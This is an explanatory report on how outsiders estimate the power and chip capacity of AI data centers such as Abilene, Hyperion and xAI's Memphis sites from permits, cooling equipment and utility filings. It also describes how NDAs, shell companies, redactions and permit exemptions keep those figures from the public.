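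The method's agreement with Crusoe's 50,000 chips is less impressive because the starting figure of 147 MW was not independent of the answer. Epoch AI chose that figure after comparing several estimates, including some from its own chip model.

A 2024 notice about the financing of the first two buildings listed their capacity as 206 MW, without specifying whether this was facility power or IT power. It was evidently IT power, since 206 MW is twice the 103 MW figure. A reader who took it for facility power and divided by 1.4 would have estimated about 70,000 chips instead of 100,000.

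The same confusion affects other Stargate sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that companies have not reported the sites' power consistently. For example, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power.

Chip counts can be ambiguous too. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module that holds two Blackwell chips, but the industry often uses it for a single chip. R&D World reported that Abilene would house up to 400,000 GB200 chips, while heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* described the plan as 400,000 modules with 800,000 chips. The power supply rules out the higher count, because 824 MW of IT power split among 800,000 chips would leave 1.03 kW for each, less than the chip alone needs.

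### What the site could do in 100 days

The amount of computation in a training run depends on the chips' speed, how long they run and their utilization, the share of their theoretical speed that they achieve in practice:

total operations = operations per second × seconds × utilization

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend some of that time waiting for data or recovering from faults, so utilization is below 100%. At an assumed 40%, all eight buildings at Abilene could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations during the run. The total would be about 5 × 10²⁷ at 30% and 9 × 10²⁷ at 50%. Utilization is different from the share of its power capacity that a site draws, because a chip can use a good deal of electricity while it waits.

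For comparison, xAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilization, Abilene could do this in about a week. A single 147 MW building could do it in under two months, so a permit for even one can be evidence of a significant AI cluster.

### When the chips or the megawatts are missing

Most filings don't identify the chips, so Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming about three months between sale and installation. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips.

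The type of chip makes a large difference to how much computing a site gets from its power. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in the world by IT power, at 1,037 MW, but third by computing capacity, at 818,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene gets about 57% more computing out of each megawatt, so comparing the two sites by power alone would put them in the wrong order.

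Computing capacity is harder to estimate for sites that will open years after the filing. Epoch AI projects that the Shackelford County data center will have 4.2 million H100-equivalents on 2 GW of facility power when it is complete in late 2028. That is about two and a half times as much computing per gigawatt as at Abilene, because Epoch AI expects chips to become more efficient. Even an exact power figure disclosed in 2025 would therefore give outsiders only a rough idea of the site's eventual computing capacity.

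Other filings give a cost but no megawatts. Estimating capacity from cost is a last resort because the result can be far off. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for construction and the rest for servers and networking. The state registrations for Building 3 at Abilene list $676 million of construction. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that implies 56 MW of IT power, little more than half the 103 MW that Crusoe reported.

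### How Epoch AI checks its estimates

For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some came from direct reports of the site's power and others from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips. Under the table's assumptions, that range corresponds to about 48,000 to 65,000 chips per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, because it considered that figure the most trustworthy and consistent.

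The cooling model is useful because nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans. It based these estimates on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The formula is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

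The cooling overhead is there because the units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies.

Epoch AI tested the model against a permit for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the towers. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kW of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to about 212 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

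Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, including Omaha, and the model was nearly exact in both. In other cases it compared the model with a less direct reference, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of this data after finding larger errors. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

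Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, which is wide for a single site. This uncertainty matters less when comparing generations of AI models, because the computation used to train the leading ones has grown about fivefold a year. A factor of 1.4 equals about two and a half months of that growth.

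The biggest mistake that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. It applied its model of evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines were actually air-cooled condensers. A permit naming the cooling equipment would have prevented the error, and a building plan showing the floor area could help an outsider notice it.

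The model cannot estimate the capacity of buildings that have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard data centers are one example, though they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. For such buildings, the generator ratings in an air permit may be a better starting point than a satellite image.

Epoch AI has also had to correct its estimates of which buildings are running and what they are for. On April 17, 2026, it put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power, assuming that four buildings were running. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only two were, and Epoch AI halved the figure, according to its *Changelog*. The other two had looked complete in a satellite image from March. Epoch AI's current total for Abilene assumes that Buildings 7 and 8 took about as long to finish as Building 3 and opened around November 1.

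Epoch AI cut its forecast for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert said the forecast had included the wrong buildings. One of them, a tent-like structure, was not for AI.

### Generating capacity and demand

Generating capacity is not a reliable measure of a data center's facility power, although on-site turbines and new power plants are among the best-documented parts of a project. The table compares generating capacity with demand at Abilene and Hyperion. The percentages range from 31% to 151%, and the same power plants can be above or below 100% depending on how much of the site an outsider includes in the comparison.

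| Power plants | Generating capacity | Demand used for comparison | Capacity as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first ten turbines | 360.5 MW | 294 MW, first two buildings | 123% |
| Abilene, first ten turbines | 360.5 MW | 1,176 MW, all eight buildings | 31% |
| Abilene, existing and proposed turbines | 1,758.5 MW | 1,176 MW, all eight buildings | 150% |
| Hyperion, first three gas plants | 2,262 MW | 2,000 MW, campus as planned in 2025 | 113% |
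| Hyperion, first three gas plants | 2,262 MW | 5,000 MW, possible full size | 45% |
| Hyperion, all ten gas plants | 7,540 MW | 5,000 MW, possible full size | 151% |

The turbines in the January 2025 filing are only part of Abilene's power supply, and the grid provides much of the rest. Treating the turbines as the whole supply would give an estimate of about 123,000 chips, less than a third of the real number. Using the diesel generators in the same filing would give only about 15,000. The turbines match the first two buildings much better than the whole site, and Crusoe may have sized them for those buildings.

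The substations are a better guide to the whole site. Their capacities of 200 MW and 1 GW add up to within a few percent of Epoch AI's estimate for the eight buildings.

Crusoe's later application could lead to the opposite error. Global Energy Monitor found 1,398 MW of new gas turbines in it, which would bring the total to one and a half times what the eight buildings need. They may be meant largely for the neighboring 900 MW site that Crusoe is developing with Microsoft. An outsider who assigned all the new turbines to OpenAI's buildings would overestimate OpenAI's computing capacity and miss a second customer.

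The first gas plants planned for Meta's Hyperion data center could supply less than half the power the site might eventually use. In 2025, Utility Dive's *Pending and signed hyperscaler deals* described three plants totaling about 2.2 GW for a planned 2 GW campus. Bloomberg's *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center* reported that the site could use as much as 5 GW at full capacity.

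The seven additional plants would turn that shortfall into a surplus, since the ten plants together would exceed the campus's potential 5 GW by half. When Meta agreed to pay for the additional plants, one of its vice presidents still said the campus could reach 5 GW, according to T&D World's *Entergy Louisiana Announces Additional Agreement with Meta to Support Hyperscale Data Center*.

With a ratio of 1.2, 5,000 MW of facility power would be enough for about 2 million Blackwell chips, and 7,540 MW would be enough for about 3 million. Treating the plants' capacity as Meta's demand would therefore add about a million chips, more than twice the number at Abilene, that the company may have no plans to install.

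### Why the result is an upper limit

A site's facility power limits how many chips of a given type it can run at their rated power, but the actual number may be well below that limit. A company may leave room for later expansion or use a building for something other than AI, as Meta did at Prometheus. Halls can also stand empty until equipment arrives. In late July 2026, Buildings 5 to 8 at Abilene had their structures and roofs in place, but Epoch AI did not yet count any of them as operational. An estimate that included them would have been double the site's running capacity.

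The limit applies only if the filing covers the site's whole power supply, which the first Abilene turbine filing did not. It also depends on which chips the site uses. A company can increase a site's computing capacity without requesting more power by replacing its chips with more efficient ones, so an estimate based on an old permit may eventually be too low.

Power figures also don't show what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model, run experiments or answer users' questions. They don't show whether the chips can all work on one job either, since Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center even if no network links them. The estimate of 7 × 10²⁷ operations for Abilene assumes that OpenAI would connect all eight buildings and use them only for one job for 100 days.

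Satellite images cannot fill these gaps, because the chips are indoors. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number, type and power use of the chips are hard to determine from such images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The user can be just as hard to identify, because AI companies often rent computing from cloud providers such as Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI says that who uses a particular data center, and how much of it, is often secret.

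## How names and figures are kept out of the record

In 2025 an unnamed company was arranging to buy thousands of acres in Mason County, Kentucky, for a data center. Residents could not find out the company's name, but they could get an idea of the project's size from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative's records. Records from that July describe a new customer with a 2.2 GW data center load due by 2031, according to Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*. In Louisiana, Meta is publicly known to be the company behind the Hyperion data center, but Entergy's public filings leave out how much power Meta wants.

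A data center's power figure is enough for a rough estimate of its computing capacity, even if the company's name is hidden. If only the name is public, readers can tell who is expanding but not by how much. Companies usually keep their names from ever entering the record by having someone else sign. They normally do give the power figure to an agency or utility, which then removes it from the public copy.

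### Shell companies, code names and land options

In Delaware and Nevada, a person can form a shell company without disclosing its owners or directors, according to Quartz. The shell can then buy land and apply for permits. In Arkansas, two Delaware companies called Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures acted for Google, and Willowbend submitted permit applications that did not mention Google. Both companies had the same manager, so an outsider who had connected one to Google would have had good reason to look at the other.

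Code names let officials discuss a project in e-mails and meetings without identifying the company. Applied Digital's data center in Boyce, Louisiana, was "Project Lightning" in some documents and "Project Pixel" in others before the company named it Delta Forge 1. (The state utility commission's Lightning Initiative is unrelated.) A code name can also help outsiders, because an odd phrase like "Project Ludicrous" is easy to search for and may link records from several offices.

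A land option is a contract that gives a company the right to buy a property later at an agreed price. Ownership doesn't change until the company uses the option, so a search of county deeds may show only the current owner. In Mason County, 18 of the 20 residents who received offers signed contracts to sell if the project went ahead. The county's industrial development authority handled the contracts, which kept the company's name from the sellers as well.

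Even a deed in a company's own name may reveal little about its immediate plans. Quartz cites research by the consulting firm McKinsey that large technology companies and developers buy promising land up to ten years before they build.

### How common nondisclosure agreements are

Officials who negotiate with a shell company often learn which company is behind it. If they have signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), that contract forbids them to reveal the company's name or other details of the project.

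The most widely quoted figure on NDAs comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center. The university reports that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company.

The study doesn't show what share of projects had an NDA, because it counts a county with dozens of data centers and one NDA only once. Some news reports, including Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, still describe its finding as 25 of 31 projects. Bonds thinks the count of agreements is probably low, because a local government may define its records in a way that lets it avoid disclosing an NDA.

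NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that, in most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. The sample is small compared with the hundreds of data centers announced in 2024, but the result fits the Virginia study. In Louisiana, reporters found that elected officials had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, although some were for projects other than data centers.

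NDAs can also keep one government from informing another. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, had signed one for Project Blue, a $3.6 billion Amazon proposal. The utilities of Tucson, the county's largest city, would have supplied the water and power, but the city's leaders said they learned about the project late in the process. One county supervisor did not realize the NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it.

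Officials may keep a project quiet even without an NDA. DeForest, Wisconsin, had not signed one, but its staff were discussing a $12 billion data center with the developer seven months before the public announcement.

### Meta's data center in Beaver Dam

In Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, Meta used two shell companies to develop a $1 billion data center. The table is based on Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* (2026).

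| Date | Event | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | The city's development corporation signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC | Nothing; the NDA covers even the project's existence |
| July 2024 | The city council votes 12–0 for an agreement with Degas LLC | The name of an unfamiliar company |
| November 2024 | The council creates a special tax district to help fund the development | That it is for a data center, but only from the agreement itself |
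| February 2025 | The development corporation announces a "potential data center project" | The type of project |
| April 2025 | A news report identifies Meta as the likely company | The probable owner |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms its involvement | The owner |

The council took both votes before any announcement, and neither the agendas nor the minutes mention a data center. Someone who opened the November agreement could have learned three months early what the project was, but not that it was Meta's.

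The secrecy delayed discovery but did not prevent it. Reporters identified Meta 16 months after the NDA, and the data center is not due to open until 2027. That left plenty of time for an outsider who needed to know about it before it started running, but not for a resident who wanted to influence the council's votes.

In February 2024, Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, in northwest Wisconsin. Two months later, the council changed its land use rules so that "warehousing" included data centers. Anyone who could see both NDAs would have suspected that the same company was considering a second site. The rule change alone was a weaker clue, since it did not name a company or a property.

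### How outsiders recover the names

Government agencies need someone to contact about a permit, so even a filing from an obscure company usually includes a person's name, an e-mail address and a mailing address. These details can reveal who is involved in a project. For example, the form that Meszaros submitted in August 2025 to transfer the Abilene turbine permits lists the new owner, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, as unaffiliated with the previous one. But the association's responsible official had an e-mail address ending in crusoe.ai, which suggests that Crusoe was still involved.

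The association's mailing address led to another company, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which is one of the Abilene project's financial backers. The address was on the 37th floor of 150 North Riverside Plaza in Chicago, where Blue Owl had subleased 27,000 square feet the previous summer, according to The Real Deal's *Blue Owl doubles office space after lucrative real estate plays* (2025). The e-mail address is stronger evidence, because companies rarely let outsiders use their domain, while unrelated firms can share a floor. A mailing address match is best treated as a lead to check against financing announcements or company registrations. The form gives the association's filing number with the Texas Secretary of State, which helps with that check.

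Deeds and internal government documents sometimes reveal the company behind a project. Huangpu reports in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* that a commissioner in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed an NDA before learning that Amazon was behind a proposed data center. The commissioner said everyone knew it was Amazon once the company had bought the land and the county had recorded the deed. NBC News used a records request to obtain a one-page Pima County memo that identified Amazon Web Services as the company behind Project Blue.

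### Why the user may remain unknown

A deed identifies the future user only if that company buys the land. The ownership and contact details on the Abilene form lead to Crusoe and Blue Owl, but not to Oracle or OpenAI.

Some developers may not have a user to name yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, a lawyer for a proposed 1.4-million-square-foot data center told officials that he was "not at liberty to disclose" the potential users. He said several were interested and that the developer would partner with one of them after getting zoning approval. The zoning file would probably look the same whether a developer was hiding a signed tenant or still looking for one.

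The owner can also change after a filing has identified it. Laidley LLC, the Meta subsidiary in the first Hyperion power case, got a new parent company called Beignet Investor. Beignet Investor was registered in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day Louisiana regulators approved the gas plants for the data center. Earthjustice's *Louisiana Regulators Asked to Investigate Shady Meta Financing Deal* reports that the arrangement left Meta with a 20% stake. Investors now own most of Hyperion, although it was built for Meta. Earthjustice represents opponents of the gas plants and is mainly worried that Meta could back out of paying the costs.

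### Redactions and exemptions from public-records laws

Public-records laws generally let agencies withhold trade secrets, meaning information valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. An agency can release a document with the sensitive parts blacked out. Outsiders can challenge a redaction, but they may have to sue.

One such lawsuit concerned a data center that Google apparently plans to build on 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia. In September 2025, the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When the Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, asked for copies, the authority blacked out the amount of water, saying that the figure was proprietary and that the authority had signed an NDA. The Rambler sued, and a judge repeatedly ruled in its favor. In February 2026 the authority released the figure, which was 2 to 8 million gallons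 a day, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

A water figure can also be a clue to power use, because evaporating a million gallons of water a day removes roughly 100 MW of heat. If the site evaporated all the water in the agreements, 2 to 8 million gallons a day would remove about 200 to 800 MW. The real figure would be lower, because cooling systems also drain some water to prevent mineral buildup, and the upper end of the range may be for later phases. The estimate is too broad to be much use by itself, but an outsider could compare it with generator permits or cooling towers in satellite images. How the site would get its power was still secret in February, because the local utility had also signed an NDA.

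The head of the water authority said that its earlier NDAs had ended when companies announced their projects, and that Google's was the first to continue afterward. An announcement usually reveals the name, so an NDA that continues after it mostly protects the figures.

Some laws exempt much more than a single number. Kentucky's public-records act exempts records about a business's prospective location if nobody has yet publicly documented its interest in the site. A Mason County resident requested impact studies, contracts and meeting minutes. Officials rejected her request and a similar one from NBC News, and both requesters lost their appeals. A redacted contract at least shows an outsider that a figure exists and where it belongs, but Kentucky's exemption can keep the whole document from the public.

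An NDA does not override a public-records law. The Schuylkill County commissioner signed his partly because the county's lawyer had advised that this made it unenforceable. But an NDA can affect how hard officials resist a records request. One in West Memphis, Arkansas, required the city to claim every available exemption. Many of the NDAs that NBC News obtained also require officials to notify the company of a request before releasing anything, giving the company time to object.

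### The dispute over Meta's power demand

In Louisiana, opponents of the seven gas plants proposed for Hyperion's expansion wanted the missing demand figure, and they also wanted Meta to show how it had arrived at that figure. Entergy could not explain this because it had taken the figure from Meta, which was not a party to the case.

The Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists tried to subpoena Meta in the case over the first three plants. The administrative law judge refused because they asked too close to the hearing. In the second case, they asked on June 29, 2026, more than three months before the hearing. Entergy and the commission's staff opposed the request.

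On July 10 the judge granted two of their five requests. She ordered Meta to provide the evidence behind its expected investment and permanent jobs, and evidence to "substantiate the amount of electricity load" the data center would need. The groups' lawyer, Susan Stevens Miller, argued that the need for the plants was difficult to dispute without this evidence.

Meta entered the case on July 14 solely to challenge the subpoena. It argued that the records contained trade secrets whose disclosure would put it at a competitive disadvantage (Muller, 2026, *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected*). It also said that complying would be a burden. Miller told the commission that when the judge asked how to narrow the request, Meta refused to discuss it. The judge upheld the subpoena in early August.

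The Louisiana Public Service Commission took up the matter on August 12. According to the transcript, the chairman, Eric Skrmetta, first proposed waiting until September. Commissioner Davante Lewis objected that a delay could let Meta argue again that the hearing was too close. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan agreed that they should decide that day but moved to cancel the subpoena. Members of the public spoke at length in favor of the subpoena, and Meta's lawyer declined to come forward for questions. The commission then voted 3–1 to overturn the judge's ruling, with Lewis opposed and the fifth commissioner absent.

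Coussan mainly argued that news reports and earlier testimony already showed the project's economic benefits, and that more detailed data was beyond the commission's role. That may be a reasonable answer to the request about jobs, but news reports and construction jobs cannot establish the project's power demand.

The subpoena would probably not have made the records public, which weakens the trade-secret argument. Miller expected Meta to mark them confidential. The commission could then have read them, as could the lawyers and experts who had signed the case's own NDA. Under the existing restrictions, even the directors of the groups that had requested the records could not have seen them. The vote made little difference to what the public could read, but it prevented independent experts from testing the forecast in private. For anyone estimating Hyperion's capacity, a confidential figure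 checked by outside experts would have been more useful than one that nobody outside Meta had examined.

### Why developers want secrecy

Developers worry that landowners will raise their prices if they know a rich company is buying. The classic example is Walt Disney, who bought 27,443 acres in Florida through dummy companies in the 1960s, at an average of $182 an acre. Once people learned that Disney was the buyer, local land prices rose more than 1,000%. Quartz also reports that some Ohio farmland rose from $30,000 an acre to more than $150,000 after it was rezoned for data centers, but because of the rezoning, this is weaker evidence that a famous buyer's name raises the price.

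Confidentiality clauses make it harder for neighbors to compare offers, so the buyer may save money at the sellers' expense. One family in Mason County received an offer of about $40,000 an acre, while another signed a contract for $60,000, though their land may have differed in value.

Competition is another reason for secrecy, since a company's choice of sites and pace of construction can reveal its strategy. It may be the best argument for withholding power figures in particular, because rivals, like other outsiders, could use them to estimate computing capacity.

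Secrecy also helps companies bargain with governments. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) notes that NDAs and shell companies can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies and play one location off against another. Critics largely agree, but want the secrecy to end because, they argue, residents end up paying for tax breaks and power lines that their officials negotiated without them.

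Applied Digital is publicly traded, so news of a planned campus could move its share price. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said NDAs help keep local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Other defenders argue that NDAs let companies tell officials more than they otherwise would. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said her agency's work "just doesn't happen" without them.

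A large data center project can go ahead despite early disclosure. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted its agreements online, including those on water and power. This one example can't show whether the parish could have got a better deal in private.

Secrecy can also hurt the developer. The mayor of St. Charles, Missouri, pleaded for months to be allowed to share details of a proposed data center called Project Cumulus. The developers refused, thousands of residents campaigned against the project, and its backers withdrew. Tucson's council rejected another proposed data center, Project Blue, after a similar outcry. Residents in both places had other objections, including water and power use, so more openness might not have saved either project.

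In Beaver Dam, the council had voted twice before residents heard about a data center. This is a counterexample to the argument of an Oracle executive, quoted by Bisnow, that the public approval process exposes all the information about a data center "NDA or not." Most reasons for hiding a company's name are much weaker once it has bought its land, but it may want to protect its power figures for years.

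### Rules and pledges on disclosure

Microsoft promised in March 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, followed by Amazon in October and OpenAI in November, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). The promises do not always cover partners and contractors. OpenAI's partners on a Wisconsin data center, for example, have two confidentiality agreements with a state economic development agency.

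Microsoft's promise should make it easier for officials to talk about a project. However, the company will still use NDAs when it buys land privately and will protect the design of its data centers, according to GeekWire. It may also share trade secrets with local governments in limited cases.

In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data center projects at the agencies he oversees. Before the ban, the state's economic development secretary had signed one with Amazon. It covered anything that officials should reasonably consider confidential, which gave them little guidance on what they could discuss. The ban does not apply to counties and townships, which make most zoning decisions. The state House also voted 171–31 to limit a tax exemption to data centers whose developers pledge not to use NDAs, but as of August the bill was pending in the Senate.

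Noël reports in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* that lawmakers in at least ten states have proposed limits on NDAs. A Georgia bill targeted agreements that hide electricity or water use, so it would have done more to reveal figures than names. Pima County now requires NDAs to end 90 days before any county vote on a project. With such a rule, Beaver Dam residents could have learned about the data center by April 2024, ten months before it was announced.

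A ban on NDAs allows officials to speak but does not require a company to tell them anything. A developer could still apply through a shell company, decline to name its tenant and claim that its power demand is a trade secret. Noël, of the consumer group Public Citizen, also wants states to make companies disclose the developer, the operator, the size of the project and its estimated energy use. These disclosures would be far more useful than a ban alone to outsiders trying to measure AI clusters.

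In March 2025, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners under a 2021 law. This made it harder for the federal government to find out who is behind a domestic shell company. Journalists and residents did not lose a source, because the reports were never public.

Louisiana's fast-track process for power plants also makes it harder to get information from an unwilling company. In the Hyperion expansion case, the commission took over the decision without waiting for the judge's recommendation, according to Lewis. Unless a court acts before the December 16 vote, the commissioners will decide without the evidence behind Meta's demand forecast.

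## Running turbines without a permit or under a lighter one

For some on-site power plants, permit documents don't exist, contain very little or appear only after the plant is running. The clearest case is xAI, which ran dozens of gas turbines in and near Memphis without an air permit. In Texas, Stargate's developers had permits for their first turbines, but of a kind that the state grants without notifying the public.

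A gap in the record doesn't prove that a company wanted to hide something, because the company may just have been in a hurry for power.

### Memphis: a permit after a year of operation

xAI started up Colossus, its first Memphis data center, in the summer of 2024 with gas turbines that had no air permit. It applied for one in January 2025, and the Shelby County Health Department issued it on July 2. The permit covers 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW.

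By then xAI had used far more than 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, says the company installed and operated at least 35 at the Colossus site, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed that number while the county was still considering the application, which covered fewer than half of them.

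The air permit was issued after the Tennessee Valley Authority had approved grid power for the site. The application came about six months after the data center started running, and the permit about a year after it started, so neither could have been used to detect the new AI cluster in advance.

The permit is still useful evidence of what xAI is now allowed to run in Memphis. It lists a single model, the SMT-130 from Solar Turbines, and requires selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Opponents appealed, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unsigned timeline. By then, xAI had already installed more turbines across the state line.

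### Southaven: turbines the state exempted

The second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its gas plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Someone searching Tennessee's air permits would therefore not find the plant. MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary registered in Wyoming, bought the land in July 2025, so the deed lists MZX Tech rather than xAI.

On July 25, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for the site. Four days later the agency replied in a two-paragraph letter that the first turbines would not need a permit. Three of them were on the site by August 1.

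Most of what outsiders know about the next few months comes from a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 14, includes aerial and satellite images and e-mails to the agency from xAI's environmental consultant, Trinity Consultants. The table combines this evidence with later evidence from the case.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Evidence |
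|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | Three on site, 16 planned | Consultant's e-mail |
| September 10, 2025 | 18 planned, 400.5 MW | Consultant's e-mail |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 on site, at least nine running | Aerial photograph and thermal image |
| December 11, 2025 | 18 operational, nine more due within a week | Consultant's e-mail |
| January 3, 2026 | At least 27 on site | Aerial photograph |
| April 7, 2026 | At least 27 on site | Satellite image |
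| April 14, 2026 | 33 on site | Satellite image |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |

The last two counts come from the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and from a Mississippi Today report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). If both April counts are right, xAI added six turbines in a week.

The e-mails contain much of what an air permit application would, including turbine models, arrival dates and pollution controls. But the agency had no reason to publish them, since it had decided that the turbines didn't need a permit. Outsiders had to request the e-mails or photograph the site.

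The two kinds of evidence can also be checked against each other. The October photograph confirmed the consultant's count of 18. The thermal image taken the same day showed hot exhaust from only nine, but according to an e-mail sent five days later, all the turbines of the two main models were operating. Both could be accurate, because a working turbine may be idle when the camera passes over, so a thermal image gives only a minimum count of working turbines.

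According to the NAACP's brief, 18 turbines were on the site by the end of August 2025, but in the September 10 e-mail, which is also among the NAACP's documents, Trinity reported that the eighteenth was still to come.

The capacity figures also need care because the NAACP's and Trinity's totals evidently use different ratings. The NAACP puts the 27 turbines at a minimum of 495 MW, only about 95 MW more than Trinity's figure for the first 18, although the nine extra machines should have added about 140 MW. The NAACP counts 13 MW for each SMT-130, while the Memphis permit implies about 16.5 MW. At 16.5 MW for each SMT-130, 25 MW for each of the ten TM2500s and 35 MW for the one M35, the first 18 total exactly 400.5 MW, and all 27 would total 566 MW. The lower ratings may allow for hot weather, when gas turbines produce less.

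A plant missing from a state's permit records can be large. Even 495 MW would be enough to power about 170,000 Blackwell chips, under the same assumptions that give 50,000 for each building at Abilene.

### The permit for a different set of turbines

MZX Tech applied for an air permit in Southaven on August 22, 2025, three weeks after the first turbines arrived, and revised the application in January 2026. The state's permit board approved 41 turbines on March 10, and the agency issued the permit the next day. The permit went through a full federal review with a public hearing. The application named an xAI employee as the responsible official, so a reader could have connected MZX Tech to xAI.

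However, the application described a future plant, not the one already running, so a reader could easily have concluded that the site had no power yet. The pollution figures would also have been misleading. MZX Tech expected the 41 permitted turbines to emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP calculates that the 33 turbines on the site in April had the potential to emit about 2,508 tons, ten times the threshold for a major source. Only the 14 smallest had selective catalytic reduction.

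xAI wrote to the state before the first turbine arrived, and its consultant kept sending updates, so there is little sign that the company was trying to hide the plant from the government. Speed is a more obvious motive, since xAI boasts on its website about how quickly it builds. The public got no notice because an exemption doesn't require any.

### The argument that the turbines are mobile

xAI's case for running the turbines without a permit has four steps:

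1. Each turbine stays on a flatbed trailer, so it is a mobile source of pollution.
2. A mobile source is not a stationary source.
3. Mississippi requires these air permits only for stationary sources.
4. The turbines therefore need no permit.

The state's letter gave a second reason, that the turbines were temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

The first argument has some basis. Mississippi's air rules exempt mobile sources but don't define the term, and the agency that applies those rules had agreed with xAI in writing. The two sides mainly disagree about the first step.

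The NAACP's reply relies on federal definitions. The EPA defines a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines don't carry anything or drive themselves, so they aren't vehicles. The remaining category, nonroad engines, normally covers engines like those in construction equipment, but it excludes any engine subject to the federal emission standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards cover gas turbines above a certain size, and all the turbines in Southaven are above it.

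xAI could respond that the standards apply only to stationary turbines, and that a turbine on a trailer isn't stationary. The standards deal with this directly. They define a turbine as stationary if it neither propels itself nor is meant to move while it works, and add that it may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability." The test is whether the turbine moves while it is generating power, and the Southaven turbines do not.

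This is the strongest reply because it addresses the very feature xAI relies on. The turbines' size makes the point clearer. An SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* compares it to two semi-trailers end to end. But size alone doesn't settle the legal question, since a very large machine can still be a vehicle.

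The EPA addressed portable turbines again in a rule published on January 15, 2026. In the passages that the NAACP quotes, the agency repeats that a stationary turbine may sit on a vehicle, and says it has historically regulated combustion turbines, including portable ones, as stationary sources and not as nonroad engines. Because the EPA presented this as its existing practice and not as a new policy, the rule made xAI's position harder to defend for 2025 as well as afterward. xAI kept running the turbines after the rule came out. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* reproduces drone footage by Floodlight that shows heat from them nearly two weeks later.

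### The argument that the turbines are temporary

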